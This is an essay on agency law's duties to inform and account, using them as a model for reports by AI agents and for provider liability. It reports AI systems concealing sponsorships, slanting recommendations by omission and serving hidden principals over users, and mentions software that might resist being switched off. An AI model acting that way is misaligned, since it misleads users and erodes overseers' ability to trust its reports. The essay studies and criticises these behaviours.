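# The Agent's Duty to Inform and Account to the Principal as a Model for Reports by AI Agents

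## What agency law is and why it makes agents report

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, such as a broker who sells a house for an absent owner or a teller who takes deposits for a bank. The agent is the person or firm that acts, and the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf, and under whose control, the agent acts. An agent can sign contracts, receive money and learn facts with legal effect for an absent principal, so the law imposes duties on the agent. These include two reporting duties, to keep the principal informed and to account for the principal's money and property. Courts developed most of these rules in the nineteenth century for people and firms. Software now does some of the same work and writes its own reports on what it has done. The purpose of the old duties determines how far they can serve as a model for those reports.

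### What makes someone an agent

The standard American definition of agency is in § 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a scholarly summary of case law. Agency arises when one person shows assent to another acting on their behalf and subject to their control, and the other agrees to do so. The resulting relationship is fiduciary, a term explained below. Deborah DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, treats each of these elements as necessary for agency.

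Assent to an agency relationship depends on outward signs. *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* (Kleinberger, 2011) uses the example of Henry II of England, who asked aloud whether nobody would rid him of Thomas Becket. Four barons then killed the archbishop. On Kleinberger's analysis, they were the king's agents, whatever Henry privately meant, because they had reasonably interpreted his outburst as a request. Even if two businesses state in their contract that neither is the other's agent, a court will still find agency if the elements are there. Agency requires neither a contract nor a fee, so a friend who agrees to sell your car as a favour is your agent.

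The principal's control over the agent separates agency from other ways of helping someone. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the sponsors of a California ballot initiative against same-sex marriage wanted to defend it in federal court after the state's officials had declined to. The US Supreme Court rejected their claim to be agents of the state, since nobody could tell them what to argue and they owed the state no fiduciary duty. Giving someone money does not by itself create control. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, recounts *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), where a website operator was not the agent of a sponsor who had given the operator $8,000 but had no right to decide what the operator published.

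A fiduciary is someone the law requires to put another person's interests before their own within a relationship. Trustees and company directors are fiduciaries. Agency is always a fiduciary relationship, as DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, while for some other relationships a court has to examine the facts to decide whether one side placed that kind of trust in the other. The parties to an agency can shape the duties and narrow what they cover, but they cannot set up an agency and then use a clause to disclaim its fiduciary character.

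### Where the rules come from

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and academics, writes the Restatements. They are not legislation and have force only as far as courts choose to follow them, which courts often do. The Institute has published three Restatements of agency, in 1933, 1958 and 2006, and DeMott credits them with making agency law more uniform across the American states. Her essays are an excellent guide to what the drafters of the third Restatement meant, because she was its Reporter, or lead drafter, but for the same reason they are not an independent assessment of it.

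Seven states, including California, have put much of their agency law into statutes, so the wording of California's Civil Code can be compared with the Restatement's. English agency law rests largely on decided cases, and DeMott and Tan (2025) find it close enough to American law to introduce both with a single definition. The German Civil Code comes from a different tradition and covers reporting duties under mandate, the relationship in which one person takes on a task for another.

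Trust law and power-of-attorney statutes are also useful here. Trust law governs people who manage property for beneficiaries, so it has developed precise rules about accounts. Power-of-attorney statutes govern agents who hold a written authority, often from an elderly relative. At common law that authority ended when the principal lost mental capacity, which was when many families needed it. DeMott notes that statutes in every American jurisdiction now allow a "durable" power that survives the loss. Durable powers create a problem for reporting, because the person entitled to the report may no longer be able to read it.

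### Informing and accounting

Suppose a woman moves abroad for a year and asks a letting manager to look after her flat. In March the tenant tells the manager that he will leave in May, and a plumber warns that the boiler will not last another winter. The duty to inform requires the manager to tell the owner both facts, because they affect what she would want to do about the flat. Over three months the manager also collects £3,000 in rent and pays the plumber £400. The duty to account requires the manager to record these sums, show the owner the invoice, be able to justify the expense and hand over the remaining £2,600, less any agreed fee.

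An agent can perform one duty and breach the other. A manager who gives the owner accurate figures but never mentions that the tenant is leaving has accounted without informing. If the manager calls the owner every week but loses all the receipts, he or she has kept the owner informed but failed to account. The duties also differ in timing. News of the tenant's departure is most useful in March, while the owner can still look for a new tenant, but the figures can usually wait until the end of the quarter.

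These two duties are among several that an agent owes, which DeMott divides into loyalty and performance. A loyal agent must not take side benefits from third parties, deal with the principal as the opposing party, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property and confidential information for other ends. Performance includes care, meaning the competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances. It also includes staying within the authority given and following lawful instructions, which older books called obedience. For the letting manager, loyalty means taking no secret commission from the plumber, care means choosing a plumber who knows boilers, and obedience means accepting no tenant with a dog if the owner has said no dogs. The owner, who is abroad, can check little of this except through the manager's reports.

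DeMott lists informing and accounting under performance, but she ties the supply of information closely to the principal's control. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, working mainly from the Restatement of 1958, places information and record-keeping within the duty of care, as part of doing the job properly. Dalley's classification suggests that agents should report what competent agents in their trade usually report, while DeMott's emphasis on control suggests that they should report what the particular principal needs to know in order to decide. An agent in a trade with lax habits could meet the duty of care and still leave the principal uninformed, which is a reason to prefer DeMott's account where the two differ.

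### Why the law imposes the duties

People appoint agents because they are elsewhere, are busy or lack the skill to do the job themselves, and for the same reasons they cannot watch the work. The agent therefore knows things about the job that the principal does not, which economists call information asymmetry. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) lists it first among the problems that AI agents share with human agents.

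Courts have reasoned similarly. In *Martin v. Heinold Commodities* (1994), the Supreme Court of Illinois held that a commodities broker had to explain its commissions and fees to prospective clients, even before the agency had begun, because they depended so heavily on what it chose to tell them. The fee structure was complex, and the clients had nowhere else to learn about it.

Ignorance would matter less if the principal had handed over the whole decision. A trustee ordinarily decides in the beneficiaries' interests without taking orders from them. DeMott contrasts this with the agent, who extends the principal rather than replacing them. The agent "elongates" the principal, who still acts, but at a greater distance. The principal may issue new instructions at any time, and may even dismiss the agent when doing so breaches their contract. The agent must interpret instructions as the principal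 would want at the moment of acting, which may differ from what the principal wanted when giving them.

All this works only if the principal knows what is going on. The owner of the flat may tell the manager to raise the rent for the next tenant, but that right is useless if she does not know that the present one is leaving. Company boards depend on their executives in the same way. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo! Inc.* (2016), a Delaware court held that a chief executive may have breached her duty by departing from the board's directives when she hired a second-in-command. DeMott adds that she may also have breached the duty to inform by keeping material changes to that person's pay package from the directors, who could hardly object to changes they did not know about.

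The principal also bears the legal consequences of what the agent does. Contracts that the agent is authorized to make bind the principal, and so do some unauthorized ones, if the principal's conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. The agent's knowledge also counts against the principal, under a rule called imputation. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, gives the example of an art collector, Isabella, who sends Bernard to buy land for a museum. Before the sale closes, Bernard learns that a third person holds an unrecorded lien on the land (a claim against it as security for a debt), but he does not tell Isabella. She takes the land subject to the lien, as if she had known about it.

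Bernard could keep quiet about the lien without being dishonest. DeMott observes that agents might hold back facts they think the principal would rather not know, and an unrecorded lien days before closing is that kind of fact. A duty to inform counters this habit and gives Isabella a chance to learn of the lien while she can still renegotiate or back out.

Dalley builds a general theory on the same allocation of risk. She argues that an agent is a kind of technology, because it lets a person do more than they could alone. Without agency law, the consequences of the agent's acts would fall on the agent or on strangers. Agency law assigns the foreseeable consequences to the principal, the person who chose to work through an agent. In exchange, the principal gets the benefits, including profits and any valuable information the agent picks up on the job, since information is a business asset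 like any other. Because the principal bears the risk that the agent will be careless or keep poor records, the principal also gets the power to demand care and good records.

One objection to Dalley's theory is that appointing an agent is a remote cause of most of what later goes wrong. Dalley concedes that the appointment resembles a background condition, but she considers it an abnormal one because the agent now deals with the world in the principal's place. A harder problem is that her theory doesn't fit some of the law. The Restatement of 1958 let an agent who was not hired to invent keep the patent on an invention, even one made with the principal's time and facilities. Dalley calls that rule unjustifiable, and the 2006 Restatement leaves it out, but in rejecting it she is arguing about what the law should be as well as describing it. For the reporting duties, her theory and DeMott's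 are best used together. DeMott's explains why the agent must speak up while there is still something to decide, and Dalley's explains why the agent must deliver the records and the balance when the job is over and there is nothing left to control.

### AI agents and the Restatement

An AI agent is a software system that runs on a language model, pursues a task in several steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Kolt stresses that it can plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine someone who types a request for a two-week trip to Bora Bora, with some beach time and some "cool experiences", and an AI agent that books and pays for the whole trip within an hour. A travel agent who did this would be an agent in law, but the software gets its name from computer science, where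 "agent" means almost anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Lord Herschell complained in an English appeal of 1897 that no word was "more commonly and constantly abused" than "agent".

The Restatement of 2006 states in comment e to § 1.04 (a comment is the drafters' explanatory note to a rule) that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." DeMott explains that both parties to an agency must be persons, able to hold rights and owe obligations. Companies and governments qualify, but a program does not, and for this purpose it is like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty machine. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee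 who went off on a "frolic" of their own, but in DeMott's view the user of a malfunctioning program cannot escape liability this way.

Scholars disagree about the comment. Kolt regards it as the apparent consensus, but points out that it is hedged with "at present" and that the drafters cited one article in support and none of the earlier work against them. Matthew Scherer argues that agency law has always expected agents to use discretion, and sometimes to defy instructions, so unpredictability should not stop it from applying to software. On the other side, Anthony Bellia argued in 2001, before the Restatement appeared, that treating bots as agents with actual authority would create a relationship unrecognisable as one of principal and agent. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as a system becomes more autonomous.

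DeMott's legal argument does not depend on the fax machine comparison, which no longer suits software that chooses its own route to a goal. A program that plans better is still not a person who can consent to a role, be sued or pay damages, and only a legislature or a court could make it one.

Both 2026 articles therefore borrow from agency law without claiming that it applies directly. Kolt uses it to spot problems. Desai and Riedl use it to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, which engineers may do by quite different means. They also worry that calling software an agent in the legal sense helps those who want to present it as nearly human. It makes sense to borrow from agency law for reports because the reasons for its duties hold whether or not a person does the work. Someone who sends an AI agent to book a trip cannot follow every step, may want to change the plan halfway, and will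 probably pay for the hotel.

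## Who owes the report when the work is done by an AI system

Someone who sends an AI agent to do a job needs a report for the same reasons as any other principal. That need can become a legal duty only if a court can identify a person or company that owes the report and can pay for mistakes in it. For a rented flat, that is the letting manager. An AI agent may have several companies and one or two employees behind it, and each can claim that the others are responsible.

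In an example from Desai and Riedl, a customer tells a shopping assistant to buy a record player with certain features for under $450. The assistant buys one for $350 and confirms the price. Another shop sells the identical model for $300, but the assistant's provider earns a commission from the more expensive shop. The confirmation is true and the price is well below the customer's limit, but she has paid $50 too much and nobody has told her why. A human buyer who did this would have been disloyal in taking the secret commission and would have breached the duty to inform by not disclosing it. The example is close to existing business practice. Desai and Riedl mention Daydream, an AI shopping service that receives a 20 per cent commission for driving sales.

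### Four candidates

The assistant did the buying, but it fails the first of the three tests of agency, which are assent, control and acting on the principal's behalf. A program is not a person, so it cannot agree to a role, and the customer cannot sue it. It does act for her in the everyday sense, and she has some control over it because she sets the task and can stop it.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted anonymously to a 2026 machine learning conference, rejects the idea that the assistant is a subagent, meaning someone whom an agent appoints to do part of the job. A subagent is personally liable to the principal and must put the principal's interests before those of the agent who made the appointment. Software cannot be liable, and the company that runs it can write instructions that override the user's.

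Some companies would like the software to be treated as the responsible party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but the Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

The provider is a more promising candidate, since it is a company with assets and an address. If it advertises an assistant that will shop for people, it is at least claiming to act on their behalf. Assent is also arguable, since the customer accepts the provider's terms of service, and a clause in them denying any agency relationship would not be decisive.

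The main obstacle is the user's lack of control. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) think the common law is unlikely to make providers or deployers owe users a duty of loyalty, because an agency relationship requires the principal to exercise direct control over the agent's actions. Cheong, Hua and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the user has little of that control. The assistant's behavior depends on its training, the tools it can call, safety filters and the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything. The user can't see or change any of these.

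Requiring "direct control" may be too strict. The Restatement accepts that a principal's control will be incomplete in practice, because no agent is an automaton. A client cannot inspect her broker's mind either. The customer with the record player can set a budget, rule out a shop and cancel the task. But she cannot tell the provider to change how its assistant ranks shops, and a company with millions of customers has probably never agreed to take such instructions from each one. If she sued the provider as her agent, the result would be hard to predict.

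The deployer's position depends on whom it has undertaken to serve. *Agents Aren't Agents* contrasts two cases. In one, a traveller tells an airline's AI agent to book a seat from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300. The software helps the traveller, but it works for the airline, and the traveller is the other party to the sale. In the other, a fictitious literary agency called LitAI uses AI agents to pitch new authors to hundreds of publishers. LitAI is the authors' agent, since it offered to represent them and uses the software to do so.

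A shop that puts an assistant on its own website is in the same position as the airline. Desai and Riedl illustrate this with the rules OpenAI published in February 2025 for its models' behaviour. The rules rank the deploying platform's instructions first, those of the developer who builds on the model second, and the user's last. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer asks a shop's assistant about a competitor's product, and the approved answer steers the customer back to the shop's own goods. Desai and Riedl conclude that if this assistant were an AI agent, it would legally be acting for the shop. The customer has no more right to a candid report from it than from the shop's human salesman.

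With some services, it is harder to tell whom they act for. In April 2025, Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", which purchases goods from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. It has since become part of a broader assistant, "Alexa for Shopping". The service looks like the customer's buying agent because it spends her money at other shops, but Amazon is also a retailer and sells advertising. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that Amazon does not tell users how the assistant weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives.

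Finally, the employee who runs the system may owe the report. Suppose the customer is a café and its manager types in the request for the record player. The manager meets all three tests, because she agreed to work for the café, takes its orders and buys on its behalf. She owed the café reports before it had any AI agents, and she still does. But she can only pass on what she knows or has reason to know, and she has never heard of the commission. She honestly tells the owner that the record player cost $350 and came in under budget. The café has an agent with a duty to inform it, but the provider, not the manager, knows about the commission.

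### Penalties and software

Even if the law treated the assistant as an agent, making it behave like a good one would be hard. The record player is a clear case of the problems Kolt uses agency law to identify, since the provider knows something the customer does not and the assistant serves an interest other than hers. He is much less hopeful about the law's usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement.

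Human agents work harder when their pay depends on the result, and they behave better when they fear a lawsuit, dismissal or disgrace. An AI agent pursues the goals its training gave it, so a fine would not deter it. Engineers might train it to value its own money, but Kolt cites Matthew Oliver's objection that software that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, which is the problem agency law exists to solve. Software that valued its own freedom might also resist being switched off. Customers could monitor the agent instead, but a customer who checks every purchase against every rival shop saves no work by using it, and AI agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for people to check them. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they may fail in the same ways.

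Cheong and colleagues argue that agency law enforces loyalty through the agent's self-interest, and that software has none. It has no income or reputation to lose and cannot go to prison.

Liability cannot deter software, but the commission in the shopping case goes to the provider, which does care about damages and bad publicity. Kolt himself notes work by Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, who argue that makers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to their reputations. He also notes Lawrence Solum's point that other non-human legal persons, such as corporations, raise a similar puzzle about punishment. Nobody can jail a corporation, but courts still hold corporations to duties because the people who run them have something to lose. So although there is good reason not to sue the assistant, that doesn't excuse the provider.

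A company may still escape liability if nobody can show that it caused the harm. Cheong and colleagues describe a chain of firms that supply data, train the model, host it and build products on it. Some of these firms know little about how others use their work. Without internal logs, an outsider cannot tell whether a bad result came from poor testing, a risk knowingly taken or a deliberate trade-off between harms. Cheong and colleagues also doubt that courts could borrow the rule that makes employers answer for their employees. That rule covers acts within the scope of the job, and courts often ask whether the employee was instead pursuing a personal purpose, a question that does not fit an AI agent because it has no personal life.

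How much this matters depends on why the assistant chose the more expensive shop. If there was a commission, somebody signed a contract with the shop and somebody arranged for the assistant to favour it. The customer may not know who they were, but a court can order companies to produce their contracts. Desai and Riedl also give a version with no commission, in which the assistant prefers the $350 seller because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause the assistant learned to value in training. Possibly nobody decided that customers should pay extra for this. The firms that trained the model, built the assistant and offered it to the public could each say, perhaps truthfully, that they did not know about the preference. Cheong and colleagues' argument is much stronger here than when the preference was paid for.

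To choose among the companies, Kolt would ask which could have prevented the harm and which has the resources to put it right. He prefers this to asking who was in control at the time, because an operator could avoid blame under that test by controlling its software less. His test points to the provider in the commission case, because the provider knew of the payment, could have changed the ranking and can afford to refund $50. For a duty to report, though, wealth matters less than access to the facts. If a small firm takes commissions through a large company's model, the small firm is the one that can tell the customer about them, even if the large company would be the better one to sue for a heavy loss.

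### Instructions the user cannot see

Lee calls the hidden parties that steer an AI agent "shadow principals". The term fits a provider whose shopping assistant ranks shops by commission, and arguably also the shop that pays the commission. The customer believes that only she instructs the assistant, but it has also received instructions that she did not write and cannot read.

Models have followed such orders in experiments. Cheong and colleagues cite a study by Addison Wu and colleagues (2026) that tested 23 language models on recommending products or services. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. When the system prompt told them to, they also promoted predatory services such as payday loans. The models did this by leaving things out and slanting how they presented the options, without outright lies. The same thing happened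 with the record player, where a customer who checked the confirmation would find no false statements.

Under established agency law, an agent who serves two principals must tell both and get their informed consent. On this view, the wrong in the shopping case is the secrecy. A customer may be content to use a free assistant funded by commissions, just as people use brokers paid by the other side, provided that she knows about the commissions and can decide how far to trust the advice.

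Consent cannot be the whole answer, because some hidden instructions protect other people, such as those that make a model refuse to help with fraud or violence. Cheong and colleagues warn that a system with undivided loyalty to its user would be an "AI henchman", a phrase they take from Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, and they treat this as evidence that an AI agent's loyalty is always divided. The comparison with human agents weakens this argument, because an agent need only obey lawful instructions. A broker who refuses to launder a client's money has not been disloyal. Likewise, a safety rule that stops the assistant from buying stolen goods denies the customer nothing that a human agent would have owed her. The commission, by contrast, costs her $50 and benefits only the people who arranged it. Desai and Riedl make a similar distinction when they ask for systems that avoid conflicts of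 interest while keeping their protections against harm to society.

Cheong and colleagues would also have companies state plainly that their systems are not fiduciaries and owe no duty of loyalty, much as financial advisers in some markets disclose whether they are fiduciaries or brokers. This would correct a false impression that the word "agent" encourages. It would do little for the buyer of the record player, who would learn that she should not fully trust the assistant but still not know about the commission or the cheaper shop. She would benefit more from their proposal that systems record each time a provider's rules or incentives override the user's goal, as long as she gets to see the record.

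### Making the companies fiduciaries

If the common law places no such duty on the provider, a legislature could. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that the US Congress make developers (the companies that train the underlying models) and deployers (the companies that offer AI agents to users) fiduciaries towards those users. A statute would create the duty, and they describe agency law as "a template for what the duty should look like".

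The proposal would place four obligations on the companies. They would have to disclose referral fees, revenue-sharing and other commercial ties that could influence the AI agent. They could not let it steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They could use the data it collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else. And they would need the user's prior consent for certain high-stakes actions.

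Genasci Smith and colleagues include the ban on steering because they do not trust disclosure alone to protect customers. A notice about commissions helps people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and can go elsewhere if they dislike it. It helps less when the customer never sees the options the assistant rejected. In the shopping case, a line in the terms of service about "payments from selected partners" might count as disclosure, but the customer would still pay $350. Under a duty of loyalty, the provider would also have to explain why its assistant had passed over the identical model at $300.

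The proposal answers the argument that no single company is in charge. It is modeled on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which makes someone a fiduciary only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. A company would owe the duty when an AI agent it controls acts with authority delegated by a user, and only within that task. A court would not have to find one company that controlled everything, but it would still have to work out which company controlled what. A firm that trains a model may also know nothing about the commissions another firm earns by using it.

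Critics of similar proposals for social media companies have doubted that a business can be loyal to its users and its shareholders at once. Lina Khan and David Pozen, whom Kolt quotes, wrote that a fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction". Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that companies in healthcare and finance already owe duties to patients and clients as well as to shareholders, and that the duties to patients and clients sometimes prevail. This answers the charge that the arrangement is impossible, but it is less reassuring about shopping, because a free assistant may have no income except from sellers, whereas a patient or an insurer usually pays the doctor.

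The shopping case also exposes a gap in the proposal. The framework would begin with sectors that are already regulated, such as healthcare and finance, so the buyer of a record player might wait years for its protection. In the meantime, the US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guidelines, which call for disclosing connections that might affect a recommendation's credibility, should in theory apply to AI agents, but Genasci Smith and colleagues find it unclear how the Commission will enforce them. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would require providers to register with the Commission and forbid AI agents to benefit the company at the user's expense.

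Private lawsuits would not fill the gap even if the duty existed. Few people sue over $50, especially if they do not know they have lost it. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want companies to report harmful incidents to the Commission as well, including serious departures from what users asked for. A regulator with many such reports can see patterns that no single customer could.

### A duty on a company and a specification for a system

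The law of agency can be applied to AI systems in two different ways. A court or legislature can place a duty to inform on a company, which must pay or face some other sanction if the customer does not get the facts. Engineers can also use the same duty as a specification for how the system should behave, and train and test the system against it. The specification can be useful even where no court would enforce the duty.

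Desai and Riedl favour this second use. Developers commonly train their models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and Desai and Riedl would add loyalty and disclosure. The shopping case shows why being helpful and saying nothing false are not enough, since the assistant did both. They also see an advantage over human agents, who have "great room to disobey" even when the law requires them to inform the principal, while software has "little room to disobey".

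That comparison is too favourable to software. Cheong and colleagues collect studies in which leading models miss more instructions as the number of constraints increases, and follow instructions much less reliably when working as AI agents. A human buyer who conceals a commission does so on purpose, but an assistant might leave it out because the instruction to mention it was one of sixty. Software has less motive than a person to keep things from the principal, but its reports can still be incomplete.

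Many of the objections in this debate apply only to the enforceable duty. For example, the fact that an AI agent cannot be sued is no reason against building one that tells the customer about the cheaper shop. Software can meet a specification without giving its assent, owning assets or fearing for its reputation, because training and testing take the place of deterrence. The specification also applies whether or not the user has a contract with the company that trained the model, and regardless of which firm in the chain caused a particular loss.

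Other objections apply to both uses. Engineers writing a specification still have to decide whose interests come first when the user and the deployer want different things, so divided control is a design problem too. An AI agent may also lack the information it needs to report on its own workings. This is, if anything, a more serious problem for the engineer, who has to make the report accurate, than for the lawyer, who only has to decide who pays when it is inaccurate.

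Cheong and colleagues regard the move from duty to specification as a loss. A court applies a legal duty to an agent's conduct afterwards, so nobody has to foresee every case. A specification, they argue, has to anticipate the cases and encode the right behaviour for them. This is true of a rule such as "state any commission above one per cent", which a sales team could get round by using a flat monthly fee. It is less true of language models, which can also follow a general instruction, such as to tell the customer anything that might change her choice of shop. This covers payments that nobody thought of, but it is harder to test because people can disagree about what would have changed her mind. A sensible specification would contain both kinds of instruction.

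The greater weakness of a specification is that it depends on someone wanting it. The provider writes the assistant's instructions and also earns the commission, so it has a reason to leave out the line about commissions. An enforceable duty would give it a reason to include that line. The provider would still need the specification, because it cannot watch every purchase and must rely on the system to produce the report. Desai and Riedl suggest that a statute might protect companies that can prove, through rigorous tests, that they followed best practice in building their systems. One easy test for the shopping assistant would be to offer it the same record player at $300 and at $350, with a commission on the more expensive one, and see which it buys and what it tells the customer.

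## Deciding what the principal must be told

An engineer testing what the shopping assistant tells its customer needs a standard for what it should have told her. Requiring a full account would not work, because she could miss the commission in a list of every page the assistant opened. Under the general American rule, § 8.11 of the Restatement of 2006, an agent must use reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows, has reason to know or should know. The duty covers a fact if the agent knows or has reason to know that the principal would wish to have it, or if it is material to the agent's duties. The principal can narrow the duty, and it does not cover facts that the agent could pass on only by violating a superior duty to someone else.

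### The conditions in § 8.11

An agent who makes a reasonable effort to inform the principal has met the duty even if the news never arrives. If the manager of the rented flat emails the owner that her tenant is leaving, and phones when she does not reply, that is enough, even if she is at sea and hears nothing for a month. If the manager instead mentioned it near the bottom of the next quarterly statement, the news would come too late.

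The manager knows that the tenant is leaving if the tenant has said so. If the tenant has only asked for a reference for another landlord and the number of a removal firm, the manager has reason to know, because anyone of ordinary intelligence would conclude that the tenant is leaving. Failing to draw that conclusion is no defence. "Should know" also covers facts the manager would have found by doing the job properly, such as a leak that the yearly inspection would have revealed. The American Law Institute uses the same wording in § 8.06, for agents who need the principal's consent to a conflict of interest.

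Senior agents may have to organise the search for facts as well as report them. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), shareholders alleged that the company's head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court let the claim proceed, holding that a corporate officer must make a good-faith effort to set up systems for gathering the information the job requires, and must report red flags to the chief executive and the board. The duty generally covers only the officer's own area, though a particularly egregious red flag elsewhere might also have to be reported. This duty is harder to breach than the one in § 8.11, because shareholders must prove bad faith, whereas an agent can fall short of reasonable effort through carelessness. For an AI agent, the provider or deployer would have to build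 the system that gathers the facts, and a failure to keep logs would be a poor excuse for not knowing them.

What the agent must report depends partly on the particular principal. If the owner asks about the lemon tree on her balcony in every email, the manager should tell her that it is dying, though few landlords would care. The manager should also tell her about a boiler fault, even though she has never asked about the boiler, because its condition is material to looking after the flat and she cannot ask about a fault she has not heard of. The manager need not research her tastes, because the rule covers only wishes that the agent knows or has reason to know.

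DeMott adds that the agent's own conduct, including inaction, can be a material fact. She considers it disloyal for an agent to stop work without notice, and cites *Maples v. Thomas* (2012), in which lawyers abandoned a prisoner on death row and nobody filed his appeal in time.

A principal can narrow what the agent has to report. The owner may tell the manager not to report repairs under £100, and the manager then has no duty to mention them. DeMott explains that company directors have less freedom to do this, because they owe duties of their own to the company and cannot shield themselves from what its senior officers know. The same limit makes sense for a manager who runs an AI agent at work. She can tell it to leave failed safety checks out of its reports, but she still has to answer to her employer for those failures.

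A principal can also ask for more. O'Hare (2019), in *Private Ordering and Improving Information Flow to the Board of Directors*, argues that Delaware law left unclear whether corporate officers owe the board a general duty to inform it. The state's corporation statute does not address the question, and she thinks the *Yahoo* decision, which DeMott cites as an example of § 8.11, made the law less clear. O'Hare proposes that companies write the duty into their bylaws, requiring the chief executive and the chief financial officer to promptly give the board all the information it needs to manage the company. The *McDonald's* judgment has since settled part of the question, but with such a bylaw nobody has to guess how a court will rule. A deployer can do the same by putting its reporting requirements in the AI agent's standing instructions.

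The exception for a superior duty usually protects another client's secrets. In *Kelly v. Cooper*, an appeal from Bermuda to the Privy Council in London, a firm of estate agents was selling neighbouring houses for two owners. A buyer agreed to buy one house and then made an offer for the other. The agents did not tell the second owner about the first deal, although someone who wants both houses may well pay extra for the second. The Privy Council found no breach, reasoning that people who instruct an estate agent know that it acts for other sellers and must keep those sellers' affairs confidential. An AI agent that serves thousands of customers will often be in the same position. The provider of the shopping assistant is not in that position, even if it has promised the shop to keep the commission quiet. If such a promise counted as a superior duty, an agent could conceal any bribe by promising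 the payer to keep it secret.

### Keppel v. Wheeler

In *Keppel v. Wheeler and Another* (1926), an English Court of Appeal case, the agents were honest and thought they had finished the job. On 28 May 1925 Keppel asked them to sell his block of flats at Walham Green in London at an asking price of £6,500, but let them know that he would look favourably on £6,000. By the next day Atkins, a member of the firm, had an offer of £6,150 from a buyer named Essam. Keppel accepted it "subject to contract", which in English law leaves both sides free to withdraw until they exchange formal contracts. Keppel and Essam exchanged contracts on about 11 June.

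In the meantime Daniel, a tenant of the flats, came home from a trip and found the particulars that Atkins had sent him. Atkins told him that the property had been sold, subject to contract. Daniel then asked whether the buyer would resell at a profit, and offered £6,750. Atkins telephoned Essam with the offer and discussed what commission his firm would charge on a resale, but he did not telephone Keppel. Essam bought the flats for £6,150 and sold them to Daniel for £6,950.

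The agents argued that their duties had ended on 29 May, when Keppel accepted the buyer they had found. The Court of Appeal held that the duties lasted until the exchange of contracts. Lord Justice Bankes accepted that the agents could stop looking for buyers, but said they had to pass on a better offer that came to them. Lord Justice Atkin thought they would also have had to tell Keppel if they had discovered that Essam was insolvent. Lord Justice Sargant set the widest test, under which the agents had to pass on information from any source that would materially influence Keppel's judgment about going on with the sale. For example, if they had heard that a public improvement scheme would take in the property and raise its price, they would have had to tell him, although the scheme had nothing to do with their work.

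The judges started with the £600 difference between the two offers and deducted the 1½ per cent commission Keppel would have paid on it, which was £9, so he received £591 in damages. They did not use the £6,950 that Daniel eventually paid, because Daniel might have got the flats for less if he had dealt with Keppel directly. Keppel had not given evidence that he would have taken the higher offer, but Atkin held that the agents had to prove he would have refused it.

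The agents kept their commission on the sale because they had acted in good faith. In Atkin's view, agents who breached their fiduciary duty would lose their commission in practically every case. The estate agents Robinson Scammell & Co also benefited from *Keppel* in a later appeal covered by Estates Gazette. They had breached their duty in good faith by talking to prospective buyers before consulting the sellers. The sellers had lost nothing, so they got no damages and had to pay the commission.

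Atkins knew about the offer and almost certainly knew that Keppel would want to hear of it, but he wrongly thought his job had ended. An AI agent can easily make the same mistake, because it typically writes its report after the last step and then stops. Suppose an agent books a hotel, confirms the booking and closes the session. An hour later, the hotel emails to say that its pool will be shut all month, and the traveller can still cancel without charge. On the reasoning in *Keppel*, she should hear about the pool, so the deployer needs a system that keeps reading the mail for as long as she can still change her plans.

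### Acts, facts and explanations

Section 2020 of the California Civil Code is narrower than § 8.11. It requires an agent to use "ordinary diligence to keep his principal informed of his acts". Read literally, this would have covered Atkins's call to Essam in *Keppel*, but not Daniel's offer, because the offer wasn't Atkins's act. The wording also doesn't clearly cover things the agent failed to do.

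The California Department of Real Estate's *Agency*, a guide for licensees, lists full disclosure of all material facts among a broker's duties. The broker must also "explain" and "counsel" about those facts so that the client can make an informed decision. For brokers who deal with a client on their own account, the guide quotes the Restatement of 1958, under which a fact is relevant if the agent should realise that it would probably affect the principal's judgment.

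Lawyers have a more detailed rule, Rule 1.4 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which American states base their own codes. A lawyer must promptly raise any decision that needs the client's informed consent, discuss how to reach the client's goals, keep the client reasonably informed about progress and answer reasonable requests for information. If a client expects help that the rules or the law forbid, the lawyer must explain that limit. The lawyer must also explain matters well enough for the client to make informed decisions, which § 8.11 does not expressly require.

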